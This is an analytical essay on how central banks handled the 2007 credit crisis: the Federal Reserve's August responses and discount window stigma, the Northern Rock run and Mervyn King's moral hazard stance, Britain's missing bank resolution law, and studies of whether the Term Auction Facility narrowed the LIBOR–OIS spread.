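Lockhart asked whether any European or Japanese institution was in serious trouble. "We don't have any direct information," Geithner replied. He pointed out that the week before, German authorities had guaranteed the debts of a fairly small institution with mortgage exposure. He thought much of the subprime debt had ended up in Europe and that more distress was likely to appear. European supervisors had not reported a solvency problem at any major institution, he said, but that did not mean there wasn't one.

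Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed asked how much of the collateral the Federal Reserve was receiving came from mortgage-backed commercial paper programmes, and Dudley could not yet tell him. Frederic Mishkin, a governor, asked whether European banks were using the ECB's money to buy commercial paper or to lend to issuers who could not renew theirs, and Dudley did not know that either. The questions were good, but nobody asked the staff to come back with answers. Some answers may well have arrived after the call.

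No one could have obtained some of the missing facts at the time. The securities were hardly trading, so no one could have established what they were worth, and no one could have known on 10 August how far American house prices would fall. The Federal Reserve also had no authority to make German or French banks open their books.

By contrast, the amount American banks had promised to lend could be added up without valuing any mortgage bonds. Covitz and colleagues took each programme's type, sponsor and kind of support from rating agencies' reports, which existed in 2007. By their figures, multi-seller programmes owed $525 billion and securities arbitrage programmes roughly another $150 billion, and banks had promised to support most of it. Banks might therefore have had to lend something like $675 billion at short notice, more than three times the amount by which the whole market shrank in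 August. The firm that cleared commercial paper trades also had records of how much each programme owed and when the debt fell due.

Geithner's report would have been different with these figures. The large banks probably could borrow easily on Friday morning, but their funding that day was little indication of what they would owe if the paper stopped selling. Geithner's staff were speaking to the banks several times a day and could have asked for the figures.

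It is reasonable to criticize supervisors for not compiling an inventory in the spring, and the participants in the call for not commissioning one. It would be unfair to expect a finished inventory one day after the freeze.

### The precedents of 1987 and 1998

Central bankers in 2007 had two recent scares to learn from. On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. The next morning the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply liquidity, and its officials privately urged banks to keep lending to securities firms. In 1998, after Russia defaulted, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed. The New York Fed brought the fund's creditors together to rescue it, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times that autumn. In both cases markets recovered within months, and the economy kept growing.

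The brief public promise of 10 August looks very much like the one of October 1987. But Lacker, the only person on the call who mentioned 1987, did so as a warning. He said that the last thing the committee should do was send a message "behind the scenes as we did in '87" that encouraged banks to make loans they would otherwise refuse. Markets were working fine, he joked, and "the quantities just happen to be zero right now in some of them". He wanted to keep the overnight rate near its target and leave the rest to lenders.

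Nobody on the call mentioned 1998, though it may well have been on their minds, since several had been at the Federal Reserve or the Treasury then. The resemblance between the two responses is limited, because the Federal Reserve soon turned to rate cuts in 1998, while in August 2007 Bernanke wanted to hold them back.

The older pattern shows more clearly in how long officials expected the trouble to last. Charles Plosser, the president of the Philadelphia Fed, asked how the Federal Reserve would decide when to stop supplying cash and how it would withdraw what it had supplied. Dudley thought the overnight rate might be erratic until the following Wednesday, when banks' two-week accounting period ended, and expected no difficulty after that. He was answering a technical question about bank reserves, but no one suggested that the shortage might last for months.

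Covitz and colleagues mention two closer precedents for August 2007. Investors refused to renew commercial paper after the Penn Central railway failed in 1970, and again after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The companies they abandoned in 1970 turned to commercial banks for emergency loans. The programmes had the same right in 2007, but this time the banks were afraid of running out of cash.

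### The discount rate cut and the fear of being seen to borrow

A bank that needs cash can borrow directly from the Federal Reserve at the discount window. Before 17 August, banks paid 6.25 percent for these loans, one percentage point more than the Fed's target for overnight loans between banks. On the 10 August call, Bernanke had mentioned cutting the discount window rate but said it wasn't obvious that a cut would help.

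Six days later he held another conference call. According to Appelbaum, he now spoke of "a certain amount of panic" and of good borrowers who could not get financing. But he still wanted to resist cutting the main interest rate until economic data clearly called for it, because he preferred "to avoid giving any impression of a bailout". Cutting the discount rate was a way to act without cutting the main rate.

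On 17 August, the Board announced in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Statement* (2007) that it had cut the discount rate to 5.75 percent and would lend for up to 30 days, renewable by the borrower. In a separate Federal Reserve *FOMC statement* (2007) published the same day, the FOMC judged that the risks to growth had "increased appreciably". Guha (2007), in *Fed moves to restore balance*, described the two announcements as an attempt to keep two jobs separate, using the discount rate to repair markets and the main rate to steer the economy. Lacker defended the same division four days later, saying in remarks collected in Wrightson's *Liquidity Measures versus Rate Responses* that turbulence in markets did not by itself require a change in the main rate.

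Not all twelve regional Reserve Banks had asked for the cut. Their directors propose the discount rate, and the Board in Washington approves it. The Board's minutes, *Discount and Advance Rates* (2007), list the votes. On 9 August, two days after Poole had made his bet, his bank in St. Louis asked for a cut to 6 percent. Seven others voted that day for no change, which is understandable because the news was a few hours old. But on 16 August, after the market had been frozen for a week, Philadelphia and Minneapolis still voted for no change, and only New York and San Francisco asked for 5.75 percent. All five governors approved that rate the same day, and the other banks then adopted it.

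Banks seldom used the discount window, and the two explanations were price and stigma, the idea that only a badly run bank would need to borrow from the Federal Reserve. A column on VoxEU, a site for economists, emphasized price, since a bank could usually borrow more cheaply from another bank. It treated the stigma mostly as a relic of the years when the discount rate was below the market rate and officials discouraged frequent borrowers.

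Price alone can explain why banks did not borrow from the discount window on the morning of 10 August, when they were paying at most 6 percent in the market and the window charged 6.25 percent. It is a less convincing reason for a frightened bank to stay away. Cutting the rate by half a point saves about $208,000 on a 30-day loan of $500 million. A rumour that the bank is in trouble could cost it far more, because other lenders might refuse to renew their loans. If every sound bank stays away for this reason, the few that borrow are likely to be weak, which makes the suspicion reasonable.

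The Federal Reserve tried to break this circle by persuading strong banks to borrow. Euromoney's *Friday August 17* named the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs among those on a conference call with its officials that morning. The officials said borrowing from the window would count as a sign of strength, The Washington Times (2007) reported. This came close to the private persuasion Lacker had warned against, though officials were asking banks to borrow from the Federal Reserve and had no say in whom the banks lent to. Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wachovia then each borrowed $500 million in loans the Federal Reserve called symbolic, according to Appelbaum.

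It is hard to see how this could have worked. Since everyone knew that these four banks did not need the money, their borrowing did not reduce the stigma for a bank that did. They also borrowed only $2 billion in total, while $190 billion left the ABCP market that month. Only banks and other deposit-takers could use the window, so a mortgage lender or an SIV had to rely on a bank to borrow on its behalf. Donald Kohn, the vice chairman of the Board, told colleagues that month, "There's no guarantee whatsoever that this thing will do what we're trying to do," but he thought it worth a try.

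On the 10 August call, Bernanke named three further steps that the Federal Reserve might take if conditions worsened, and it eventually took all of them.

| Step named on 10 August | When the Federal Reserve took it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the discount rate | 17 August 2007 | 7 days |
| Cut the main interest rate | 18 September 2007 | 39 days |
| Supply dollars to Europe through the ECB | December 2007 | About 4 months |

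The third wait is the hardest to defend. Foreign banks were already paying more for dollars than American banks on the morning Bernanke raised the idea, and the remedy did not depend on evidence about the American economy. The case for waiting to cut the main interest rate is stronger, because inflation was a real concern and employment did not begin to fall until September. Poole, looking back in 2013, thought none of this mattered much and that the outcome would have been different only if regulators had restrained subprime lending between 2004 and 2006. He may be right about the losses, but how fast lenders withdrew also depended on what they could find out about the banks, and regulators could still have acted on that in August 2007.

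## Northern Rock and the Bank of England's fear of moral hazard

On 13 August 2007, two working days after the money markets froze, a British mortgage bank called Northern Rock warned its supervisor that it would be in difficulty if the markets stayed frozen. The Bank of England knew by the next day. Savers found out a month later from the BBC, and queued outside the branches to take their money out. The day before the BBC's report, Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, had written to Parliament that he would not lend more freely to banks, mainly because he was worried about moral hazard. Fisher and Lacker had raised the same worry on the FOMC's conference call, but King had more influence over the Bank's policy than they had over the Fed's.

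### How Northern Rock paid for its mortgages

Until 1997 Northern Rock was a building society, a savings and mortgage institution owned by its customers. Building societies may not rely heavily on money borrowed in financial markets, but this limit no longer applied once Northern Rock became a bank. In *Reflections on Northern Rock*, the economist Hyun Song Shin (2009) traces what it did next. Its assets grew from £17.4 billion in June 1998 to £113.5 billion in June 2007, about 23 percent a year. Its retail deposits, the savings of ordinary customers, grew only from £10.4 billion to £24 billion, so it borrowed most of the rest. The table uses Shin's figures, and the shares are of the four main sources of money before the crisis.

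| Source of money | June 2007 | Share | December 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitised notes (bonds that repay investors from a pool of mortgages) | £45.7 billion | 44% | £43.1 billion |
| Wholesale borrowing from banks and other institutions | £26.7 billion | 25% | £11.5 billion |
| Retail deposits | £24.4 billion | 23% | £10.5 billion |
| Covered bonds (long-term debt secured on particular mortgages) | £8.1 billion | 8% | £8.9 billion |
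| Emergency loan from the Bank of England | None | | £28.5 billion |

Northern Rock also had very little capital. Shin calculates that in June 2007 its assets were 58 times its common equity, the stake of the shareholders who control the bank. That was about twice the ratio at the big American investment banks, and it meant that a 1.7 percent fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the common equity.

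On 29 June the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks, allowed Northern Rock to hold less capital. It approved the bank's use of an advanced method under Basel II, the successor to the capital rules that Bernanke thought inadequate. The risk weight on the bank's home loans then fell from 50 to 15 percent, according to *Shattered on the Rock?* (Milne and Wood, 2008). With minimum capital set at 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, that lowers the capital needed against a £100,000 mortgage from £4,000 to £1,200. Less than four weeks after the approval, the bank raised its interim dividend by 30 percent.

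The FSA did ask about cash as well as capital. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, told MPs that in July the regulator had been very unhappy with Northern Rock's stress tests and had asked for new ones that covered a shortage of funding. Adam Applegarth, who ran the bank, remembered the request as mainly about falling house prices.

### The run before the queues

Northern Rock had made virtually no subprime loans, and fewer of its borrowers were behind on their payments than was usual in the industry, but its lenders still withdrew. It took in a net £2.5 billion of wholesale money in the first half of 2007 but lost a net £11.7 billion of it over the whole year, so about £14 billion left in the second half. The lenders were professional investors, and many of their loans ran for months at most, so they could withdraw by not renewing them, without queuing at a branch.

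Shin attributes their behaviour to their own losses. Suppose a lender has £5 billion of capital and keeps its assets at 20 times that, or £100 billion. If it loses £500 million on American mortgages, its remaining £4.5 billion of capital supports only £90 billion of assets, so it has to shed another £9.5 billion. The easiest way is to let short loans expire, even if the borrowers are as sound as they were in July. On this account, investors were cutting back everywhere rather than singling out Northern Rock as a bad bank, and it was the bank that needed them most.

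The securitised notes were a slower danger, since their average life was more than a year. Milne and Wood think them more important than Shin does, because the bank had to keep selling new notes to repay the old ones. All three agree that Northern Rock planned to issue about £5 billion of notes on 17 September, found no buyers, and had no other way to raise the cash. The rescue therefore came in mid-September.

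Most savers had no reason to follow any of this. Retail deposits are normally a bank's steadiest source of funding, and Northern Rock's stayed in place for a month after professional investors began to pull out.

### A month of private discussion

Three authorities shared responsibility for British banks. The FSA supervised individual firms, the Bank of England looked after the stability of the whole system, and the Treasury decided on any rescue that put public money at risk. All three heard about Northern Rock quickly. King knew on 14 August and Alistair Darling, the finance minister, on 15 August. On 16 August the bank's chairman, Matt Ridley, telephoned King, and they discussed emergency support. The recognition lag, at least for the shortage of cash at this one bank, was therefore under a week, and the decision lag was another four weeks.

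Officials spent most of that time hoping to avoid a rescue, either because markets would reopen or because a bigger bank would buy Northern Rock. One large high-street bank was interested for two or three days, but it wanted to borrow as much as £30 billion from the Bank of England for two years at ordinary commercial rates. King advised against it and Darling agreed. Lawyers had told King that such a loan would count as state aid under European law, and both men thought they would have to offer the same terms to any other bidder. King also said that the takeover rules for listed companies prevented a sale over a weekend, since shareholders must have time to consider a bid.

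Applegarth answered that nobody needed to complete a sale in two days, because an announced offer from a famous bank would have been enough to keep savers calm. King thought that publicly offering a £30 billion state loan to any willing buyer would have been a disaster for Northern Rock. He may be right, but what the authorities announced instead was also a disaster, and by the end of December the Bank had lent £28.5 billion to Northern Rock itself. The bidder, however, never made a firm offer and might have walked away even with the loan. The search for a buyer ended on 10 September.

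### King's letter of 12 September

In August several banks had asked the Bank of England for extra cash without a penalty rate. Other people wanted it to lend for longer and to accept a wider range of collateral. Banks could already borrow as much as they needed from it, but only against good collateral and at one percentage point above its main interest rate.

King turned down all these requests in a letter and paper to the Treasury Committee, the MPs who examine the Treasury and the Bank. He called the question of long-term cash "the most difficult issue facing central banks at present", according to the Birmingham Post. In the paper's conclusion, reprinted in *Tough Talk from BofE's Mervyn King* (Calculated Risk, 2007), he doubted that ordinary lending against good collateral would bring down LIBOR. To do that, the Bank would have to lend for months against assets that private lenders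 would not accept, and he thought this would reward careless banks.

An invented example of two banks, each holding £10 billion of mortgages, shows why. The careful one borrows for several years at a time, which costs it an extra 0.3 percent, or £30 million a year. The careless one borrows for a month at a time and saves that £30 million. After five years the careless bank is £150 million ahead, and then the market freezes. If the central bank lends it £10 billion for three months with no penalty, the careless bank has lost nothing by its choice, and the careful bank has wasted its money. A penalty of one percentage point would cost the careless bank only £25 million over those three months. The bank would have to pay it for a year and a half to lose its advantage. King argued that many banks would therefore choose to borrow short, and that the next crisis would be bigger.

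King gave two reasons why he thought the system could cope without this help. Banks as a whole were strong enough to take back the assets of the vehicles they had sponsored, and investors would gradually work out what asset-backed securities were worth, after which trading would recover. Bernanke had told the FOMC in August that cash would help the market to find prices, but King expected the market to find them with less help.

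He did allow that rescuing the careless could be justified if there were "strong grounds" for thinking that refusal would do economic damage that outweighed the future moral hazard. The Financial Express' *The Bank of England loses a game of chicken* quotes the passage. The letter's argument therefore depends on how likely it was that trouble at one bank would spread.

When King sent the letter, officials had known for two days that they would have to rescue Northern Rock. The economist Willem Buiter's *(Northern) Rock* (2007) contrasts the letter's warning about moral hazard with the rescue that followed a day later. The two are more consistent than they look, because the Bank charged Northern Rock a premium and took collateral, whereas the letter was mostly about cheap loans to all banks. But the public could not have been expected to follow that distinction, and anyone who read on Wednesday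 that the system was strong had reason to be alarmed by the rescue on Thursday.

### The leak and the guarantee

The authorities meant to announce the loan on Monday 17 September, which would have given Northern Rock a few days to strengthen its website and prepare its staff. On the afternoon of Thursday 13 September, rumours reached the markets, and officials moved the announcement to 7 the next morning. The BBC reported the story at 8.30 that evening. The official statement on Friday said the FSA judged Northern Rock to be solvent, with a good loan book. Long queues formed that day, the website crashed and customers could not get through by telephone.

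In three days savers withdrew £4.6 billion, about a fifth of their deposits, and the share price fell by more than half, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). On Monday 17 September the Treasury said it would guarantee the deposits. The queues disappeared, though savers took out another £4.4 billion by the end of the month. Over 2007 as a whole, the bank's postal, telephone, internet and offshore accounts together lost 56 percent of their money, compared with 46 percent for the branch accounts, whose holders had been photographed queuing.

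Applegarth and Ridley blamed the leak and thought that an orderly announcement on the Monday would have made a run less likely. Such an announcement might have shortened the queues, but it would not have changed what savers stood to lose.

### What a saver with £35,000 stood to lose

In 2007, Britain's deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the rest, up to a total deposit of £35,000. A saver with £35,000 was insured for £31,700, leaving £3,300 at risk.

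The saver could move the money to another bank at much the same interest rate, so leaving mainly meant spending a morning in a queue. If we value that morning at £50, leaving was worthwhile when the chance of failure was above about 1.5 percent (£50 divided by the uninsured £3,300). That assumes the saver would never recover any of the uninsured money. If a failed bank eventually repaid 90 percent of it, the loss would be only £330, and the chance of failure would have to be above 15 percent. On these figures, a calm saver who trusted the FSA could have stayed at home.

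But the saver would also have had to wait months for the money, because British law had no special procedure for failed banks and treated depositors like the creditors of any other company. For someone about to buy a house, or living on the account, that is worse than losing £330. The wait also gave people with less than £2,000 a reason to queue, although the scheme covered them in full. Each withdrawal made the bank more likely to fail, and people could see others withdrawing. The ICMA Centre, a British university finance centre, retells the story of a teller who spent the Friday outside her branch telling people that their money was safe, while others joined the queue because they saw one.

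Mayes notes in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode* that Britain's deposit insurance was more generous than that of much of the European Union. In the standard theory of bank runs, insured savers have no need to hurry because they are assumed to get all their money back quickly. King told MPs that once the run had started, "people were not behaving illogically in joining in" (BBC News, *Highlights from Mervyn King's testimony*, 2007).

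The Treasury's guarantee meant that depositors no longer faced a loss or a wait for their money. Ministers could have announced it with the loan on Friday morning, but officials had not planned it. One argument for holding back was that customers of every other bank might ask for the same promise. The authorities should have settled that question in the four weeks before they announced the loan. Instead, they made the promise after the television pictures had already done harm.

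### The reversal and King's defence

On Wednesday 19 September, a week after his letter, King announced that the Bank would put £10 billion into the money markets on terms he had just refused. Banks could now offer a wider range of collateral, including mortgage debt, according to a BBC report archived by the news-tracking site News Sniffer. The Independent's *Credit crisis* called the move a U-turn.

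The Treasury Committee questioned King the next day. He said that the new lending was capped in total and for each bank, which kept the insurance small, according to The Independent's *Bank chief defends money market cash injection*. He also said that there was no threat to the stability of the banking system and that acting sooner would have been "irresponsible", as *King questioned over Northern Rock debacle* reports. The high-street run on Northern Rock could justify a change of mind under the test in his own letter, since it was new evidence that trouble might spread. It is less clear why the same caps would not have met his objection in August.

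His other defence was legal. The Independent reported that he would have preferred to lend to Northern Rock in secret, but said he had "strong legal advice" against it. The obstacle was the Market Abuse Directive, a European law in force since 2005. The legal blog Head of Legal agreed that Northern Rock, as a listed company, would have had to disclose the loan. Haynes, a lawyer writing later in an academic journal, thought the drafters of the market abuse rules had not had bank rescues in mind.

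Secrecy would probably have failed anyway. The Treasury Committee found the barriers to covert support "real and probably insuperable" (quoted by the political blog Left Foot Forward), partly because markets would soon have noticed a large loan and identified the borrower. The loan to Northern Rock was enormous by the end of the year. Varma, a professor who had admired King's paper a week earlier, also objected on principle, calling secret lending "totally unacceptable" in *Bank of England U-Turn* because investors are entitled to know what is happening to a company they own.

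The legal defence explains why the Bank could not hide the loan, but it does not excuse the poor preparation for announcing it. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, *The run on the Rock* (January 2008), said the authorities should have finished and announced the operation within hours of deciding on it. The MPs held Northern Rock's directors mainly responsible for its "reckless business model" and said the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. They thought Darling was right to authorise the loan. They wanted to keep the three-way division of duties, although they found nobody was clearly in charge. Geoffrey Wood advised the committee and co-wrote *Shattered on the Rock?*, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

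### Testing the moral hazard argument

King was right about the incentive. In October he compared Northern Rock with Countrywide, the American lender, which had paid banks millions of dollars a year for the right to borrow in an emergency and drew $11.5 billion on 17 August. Northern Rock had bought much less of this protection. Its lending after the rescue also supports him. Between September 2007 and February 2008, while it depended on public money, it wrote more than £1.8 billion of "Together" loans, which could reach 125 percent of the value of a home. About £1 billion of that was lending it had promised before September. The National Audit Office noted that the Treasury could have sought to limit such lending.

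He was probably also right that lending more freely to the whole market in August would not have saved Northern Rock. Applegarth suspected that it would have, and the British Bankers' Association thought it might have helped. Milne and Wood consider it very unlikely, because the cash would have gone to banks that were hoarding it, so a general operation would have had to be huge before any reached Northern Rock. Darling pointed out that lenders had failed in the United States and got into trouble in Germany even though the central banks there had lent more readily.

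King's claim that the other central banks had done much the same is weaker. He told MPs in November that the ECB had not increased its total lending since early August and had only moved some of it from one-week to three-month loans. But that change matters a great deal to a bank that fears it won't be able to renew its loans.

The case for restraint depends on whether the harm from encouraging recklessness outweighs the added risk of a panic. Suppose, for illustration, that a general panic would cost Britain £70 billion, roughly 5 percent of a year's output, and that the extra recklessness caused by easy lending would eventually cost £5 billion. Lending is then the better choice if refusing would raise the chance of a panic by more than about 7 percentage points. Nobody knew the real figures. King's view that the banks were strong implied that refusing would raise the chance of a panic very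 little, and he and his critics disagreed mostly about this.

The evidence was mixed on whether Northern Rock was a special case. At the end of 2006 its deposits equalled 31 percent of its loans, the lowest ratio among the ten largest British banks and building societies. No other was close, which suggests that it was a special case. However, HBOS, a bank more than four times its size, was at 49 percent, and across large British banks the median share of funding from outside retail deposits rose from 28 percent in 2000 to 48 percent by the end of 2007. After the run, savers mostly moved their money to other banks and building societies, and no queues formed at them. This gives King only limited support, because the government intervened on the second working day of the run, so we can't tell whether it would have spread. The Treasury had decided by then that the risk of contagion was rising.

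Lending too readily is also easier for a government to correct than wrongly refusing to lend. If it lends too readily, it can tighten the rules on funding afterwards, though banks will lobby against this and may succeed. If a panic spreads because it refused to lend, it cannot go back and prevent it. This favours lending early when the chance of contagion is uncertain, and punishing somebody for the carelessness later.

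Stephen King wrote in a newspaper column, *The longer-term consequences of the sub-prime crisis have yet to be seen*, that the governor's position could work only if the FSA found a buyer. The owners and managers, not the savers, had chosen the funding model. To make the owners pay while protecting the savers, the government needed the power to take the bank away from its shareholders. Because it lacked that power, any help for savers also helped the owners to some extent, which made moral hazard look like a reason to do less.

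### The law that was missing

Officials had known about the gap for years. Exercises the three authorities ran from 2004 showed they had no settled way to handle the failure of an important bank. The Treasury did not treat the problem as urgent while the economy was doing well. It started a project on it in early 2007 and aimed to publish proposals that autumn.

In late September 2007 the Treasury reviewed the options for Northern Rock. Insolvency would have locked savers out for months and might have cost taxpayers between £2 billion and £10 billion. Winding the bank down was impractical because its staff closed accounts by hand. Repaying everyone was estimated to take 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in a quarter of cases. Public ownership had no legal basis, and no bill had been drafted. The Treasury assigned a team to work on public ownership as a fallback and kept looking for a private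 buyer, partly because it feared for London's reputation with investors.

The search lasted until February 2008. By then the guarantees covered up to £51 billion of the bank's debts. The Treasury estimated that public ownership would cost a net £1.3 billion, assuming the bank was later sold for £1.2 billion, against £1.9 billion to £2.2 billion for the private bids. The Treasury chose public ownership that month, Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act, and the government took over Northern Rock on 22 February, at most three weeks after the decision.

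The absence of a law was a real obstacle in September, but Parliament could have passed one at almost any time if ministers had asked. They asked only after Northern Rock had failed publicly and a five-month search for a buyer had been unsuccessful. The Public Accounts Committee's *Creation and Sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012) concluded that the Treasury was slow to nationalise the bank because it lacked the necessary skills and understanding, and put the expected cost to taxpayers at about £2 billion.

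The new powers proved useful within months. When Bradford & Bingley, another former building society, ran into trouble in September 2008, the authorities had already been watching it and could act quickly under the 2008 Act. The Act allowed ministers to take over or transfer a bank that threatened financial stability, but it did not add capital to banks that were still open and losing money.

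## Whether the banks were short of cash or short of capital

When Mervyn King refused the banks' requests in September 2007, he argued that the system was strong enough to cope. The Federal Reserve lent more readily, but it also assumed that the large banks were sound. On that view the banks needed cash on better terms, and in December the Federal Reserve began to auction loans to them. If the view was wrong, the loans gave the banks more time but did not reduce their losses.

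### What each diagnosis predicts

If banks refuse to make three-month loans because they may need the cash themselves, central bank loans of a month or more ease that worry, and the LIBOR–OIS spread should narrow. If they refuse because they fear the borrowers will default, central bank loans don't reduce the borrowers' losses, so the spread should follow the perceived risk of failure and stay wide until the borrowers get new capital.

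The size of the spread fits either account. *A Black Swan in the Money Market* (Taylor and Williams, 2009) calculates that it averaged 11 basis points from December 2001 to 8 August 2007 and about 67 over the next twelve months. At 67 basis points, a lender earns about $168,000 extra on a three-month loan of $100 million. If a failed bank eventually repays 90 percent of such a loan, the lender loses $10 million, so the extra interest covers the expected loss when the chance of failure is about one in sixty. If the bank repays only 40 percent, the extra interest covers the expected loss when the chance is about one in 360. A one-in-sixty chance seems high for a large bank in 2007, but one in 360 does not, so a lender's view of the spread depended on a recovery rate that nobody could observe.

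The FOMC heard both diagnoses on 18 September 2007, the day it first cut its main interest rate. According to the transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 18, 2007*, William Dudley now expected subprime losses of $100 billion to $200 billion, twice the range Bernanke had mentioned to senators in July. Dudley listed three pressures on the banks: they could no longer sell many of the mortgages they made, they had to support commercial paper programmes, and they might be stuck with loans they had promised for company buyouts. He thought the commercial paper was the most important. Banks with spare money were protecting themselves by lending it overnight, which left little for longer loans. Dudley attributed the rise in longer-term rates both to this shortage and to worries about whether borrowers would repay.

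All three pressures increased the assets banks had to hold, and banks must hold capital against their assets. If the requirement is 8 percent, a bank that takes back $50 billion of loans needs another $4 billion of capital even if every loan is good. So a bank could run short of capital without having lost anything, which is easy to miss when cash and capital are contrasted. Dudley said the adjustment was far from over, but he expected the uncertainty about banks' needs to lessen with time.

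### How the auctions worked

At that meeting the committee also discussed ways to stabilize the money markets, and two deputy directors from the Federal Reserve Board's bank supervision division joined for that part. Few banks had borrowed from the Fed after it cut the discount rate. They had turned instead to the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders whose loans to banks rose by $110 billion in August. Dudley said banks preferred these loans because they were cheaper, ran longer and carried no stigma.

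Price was one reason banks avoided the discount window. From 17 August to the end of 2007, the expected discount rate averaged 5.056 percent and one-month LIBOR averaged 5.055 percent, according to Armantier, Krieger and McAndrews in *The Federal Reserve's Term Auction Facility*, so a bank saved nothing by borrowing from the Federal Reserve. Stigma was another. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011) estimate that banks paid about 44 basis points more elsewhere to avoid the window, and 126 more after Lehman Brothers failed. On a 30-day loan of $500 million, 44 basis points comes to about $183,000. Mervyn King later said of this stigma, "I do not think we were conscious of this before the crisis started" (quoted in Hu and Zhang).

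In 2000, the Federal Reserve studied auctions as a way to lend to banks. It announced the Term Auction Facility (TAF) on 12 December 2007, 85 days after the September meeting. Funding conditions had steadied in October, which may have made the idea seem less urgent, but worsened in late November, when one-month loans began to run past the end of the year. The facility needed no new law, so the delay was an ordinary decision lag.

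At each auction, the Federal Reserve offered a fixed sum in 28-day loans. Banks telephoned their regional Reserve Bank with the amount they wanted and the rate they would pay, which could not be lower than the one-month OIS rate. The Federal Reserve filled the highest bids first and charged every winner the rate of the lowest successful bid. Suppose it offers $20 billion and receives bids for $8 billion at 4.90 percent, $7 billion at 4.75, $9 billion at 4.65 and $10 billion at 4.40. The first two banks get all they asked for, the third gets the remaining $5 billion, the fourth gets nothing, and all three winners pay 4.65 percent.

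This design made it harder to read weakness into a bid. Between 52 and 93 banks bid at the same time in each of the first ten auctions, and competition set the price. Madigan (2009), the FOMC's secretary during the crisis, pointed out that no bank could be sure of winning. The money also arrived three days after the bidding, so the auction was no use to a bank that would run out of cash that night. The design seems to have worked, since researchers cited by the Atlanta Fed found that banks often paid more at the auctions than the discount window would have charged them.

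The table gives a selection of the auctions that Taylor and Williams list.

| Day of bids | Amount | Lowest rate allowed | Rate winners paid | One-month LIBOR next day | Bids as a multiple of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2007 | $20 billion | 4.17% | 4.65% | 4.95% | 3.08 |
| 10 March 2008 | $50 billion | 2.39% | 2.80% | 2.89% | 1.85 |
| 7 April 2008 | $50 billion | 2.11% | 2.82% | 2.72% | 1.83 |
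| 19 May 2008 | $75 billion | 1.99% | 2.10% | 2.43% | 1.13 |
| 28 July 2008 | $75 billion | 2.01% | 2.35% | 2.46% | 1.21 |

The Federal Reserve held two auctions a month, and about $40 billion in loans was outstanding at the end of 2007 and $150 billion by the summer of 2008. It then expanded the auctions, scheduling $900 billion for the end of 2008. Lending peaked at about $493 billion in March 2009, according to the SourceWatch wiki page *Term Auction Facility ("TAF") (Fed)*.

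The TAF did not add to the total amount of money in the banking system, at least until the autumn of 2008. When the Federal Reserve lent $20 billion through the TAF, it sold $20 billion of securities to take the money back out, because otherwise the overnight rate would have fallen below its target. In effect, it took collateral that banks could not easily borrow against and gave the market Treasury securities in exchange.

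At the auction of 19 May, banks bid for only about $85 billion, so nearly every bid succeeded. The winners paid 2.10 percent to borrow for a month, when LIBOR was 2.43 percent. A bank with spare collateral could have borrowed $1 billion from the Federal Reserve and lent it to another bank for the month at a profit of about $257,000. If the other bank's failure would cost the lender $100 million, a one in 390 chance of failure was enough to wipe out the expected profit. Few banks can have been desperate for cash by then if the auction rate was so low, and it looks as though a modest fear of default was keeping LIBOR above that rate. This was only one auction, though, and banks may have wanted to keep their collateral for emergencies.

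### Did the auctions narrow the spread?

Taylor and Williams tested the two diagnoses with daily figures from 2 January 2007 to 8 August 2008. They used regressions, which estimate how much the spread moves with each factor when the others stay the same. They measured the fear of default with three market prices. The first was the cost of a credit default swap, which insures a lender against a borrower's default, for 15 of the 16 banks whose rates make up dollar LIBOR. The second was the gap between the rates on unsecured loans and repo, and the third was the gap between the rates at which two groups of banks could borrow yen in London and Tokyo. To measure the TAF's effect, they marked the day of each auction and the four days after it.

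Fear of default explained a great deal. When the cost of insuring the banks' debt rose by one percentage point, the spread rose by about 0.56 points. With that cost taken into account, the five auction days together lowered the spread by 9 basis points, but the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was 27. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. With the yen measure instead, the auctions appeared to raise the spread by a total of 93 basis points, which is implausible. Taylor and Williams wrote that no version of this test gave an effect that was both negative and significant, although their table contains one, a reduction of 13 basis points with a standard error of 5. Overall, they concluded that the TAF had no reliable effect.

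They also argued against a shortage of cash by pointing to certificates of deposit, which banks sell to borrow from investors other than banks. If banks were merely hoarding cash, a sound bank could have borrowed from these investors at the old low rates, but the rates on certificates followed LIBOR closely. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that these investors were not short of cash themselves. In August people had moved money out of the funds that buy bank debt and into funds that hold only Treasury securities, so some of the banks' other lenders were short of cash too.

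McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang (2008), in *The Effect of the Term Auction Facility*, reached the opposite conclusion from nearly the same prices. They tried to explain the daily change in the spread instead of its level, using a sample that ended on 24 April 2008. They marked every day on which a central bank announced something about the TAF or carried out part of an auction. On average, each such day lowered the spread by 2.1 basis points. Announcements lowered it by 6.2 and routine auction steps by 1.2. If every fall lasted, the total reduction by late April was 57 basis points, with a standard error of 19.

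An invented example shows why the choice matters. The spread is 80 basis points for five days, falls to 78 on the sixth because of an auction, and stays there until the tenth. It falls by 2 on the auction day and doesn't change on any other day, so a test based on changes gives the right answer. A test based on levels compares 78 on the auction day with the average of the other nine days, which is 79.1 because four of them also benefit from the auction. It finds a fall of only 1.1. The more lasting the effect, the worse this test does. The real sample had a further problem, because it began in the calm months of early 2007 and every auction came after the spread had jumped. Unless the measures of default risk account for the whole jump, the spread looks high on the days after an auction simply because they fall in 2008.

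The level of the spread also drifts, with each day's figure almost the same as the day before plus a small shock. Comparing two drifting series often suggests a relationship that does not exist, or hides one that does. In the 2017 version of their paper, McAndrews and colleagues built 100,000 artificial series in which a single TAF event lowered the spread permanently by 2 basis points. The test based on levels gave an average fall of 1.34 basis points, and the result was significant in 5 percent of cases, about what chance alone would produce. The test based on changes gave the correct average but detected the effect only 10 percent of the time. A single event of this size is very hard to detect in such data, and McAndrews and colleagues needed a few dozen events to find anything.

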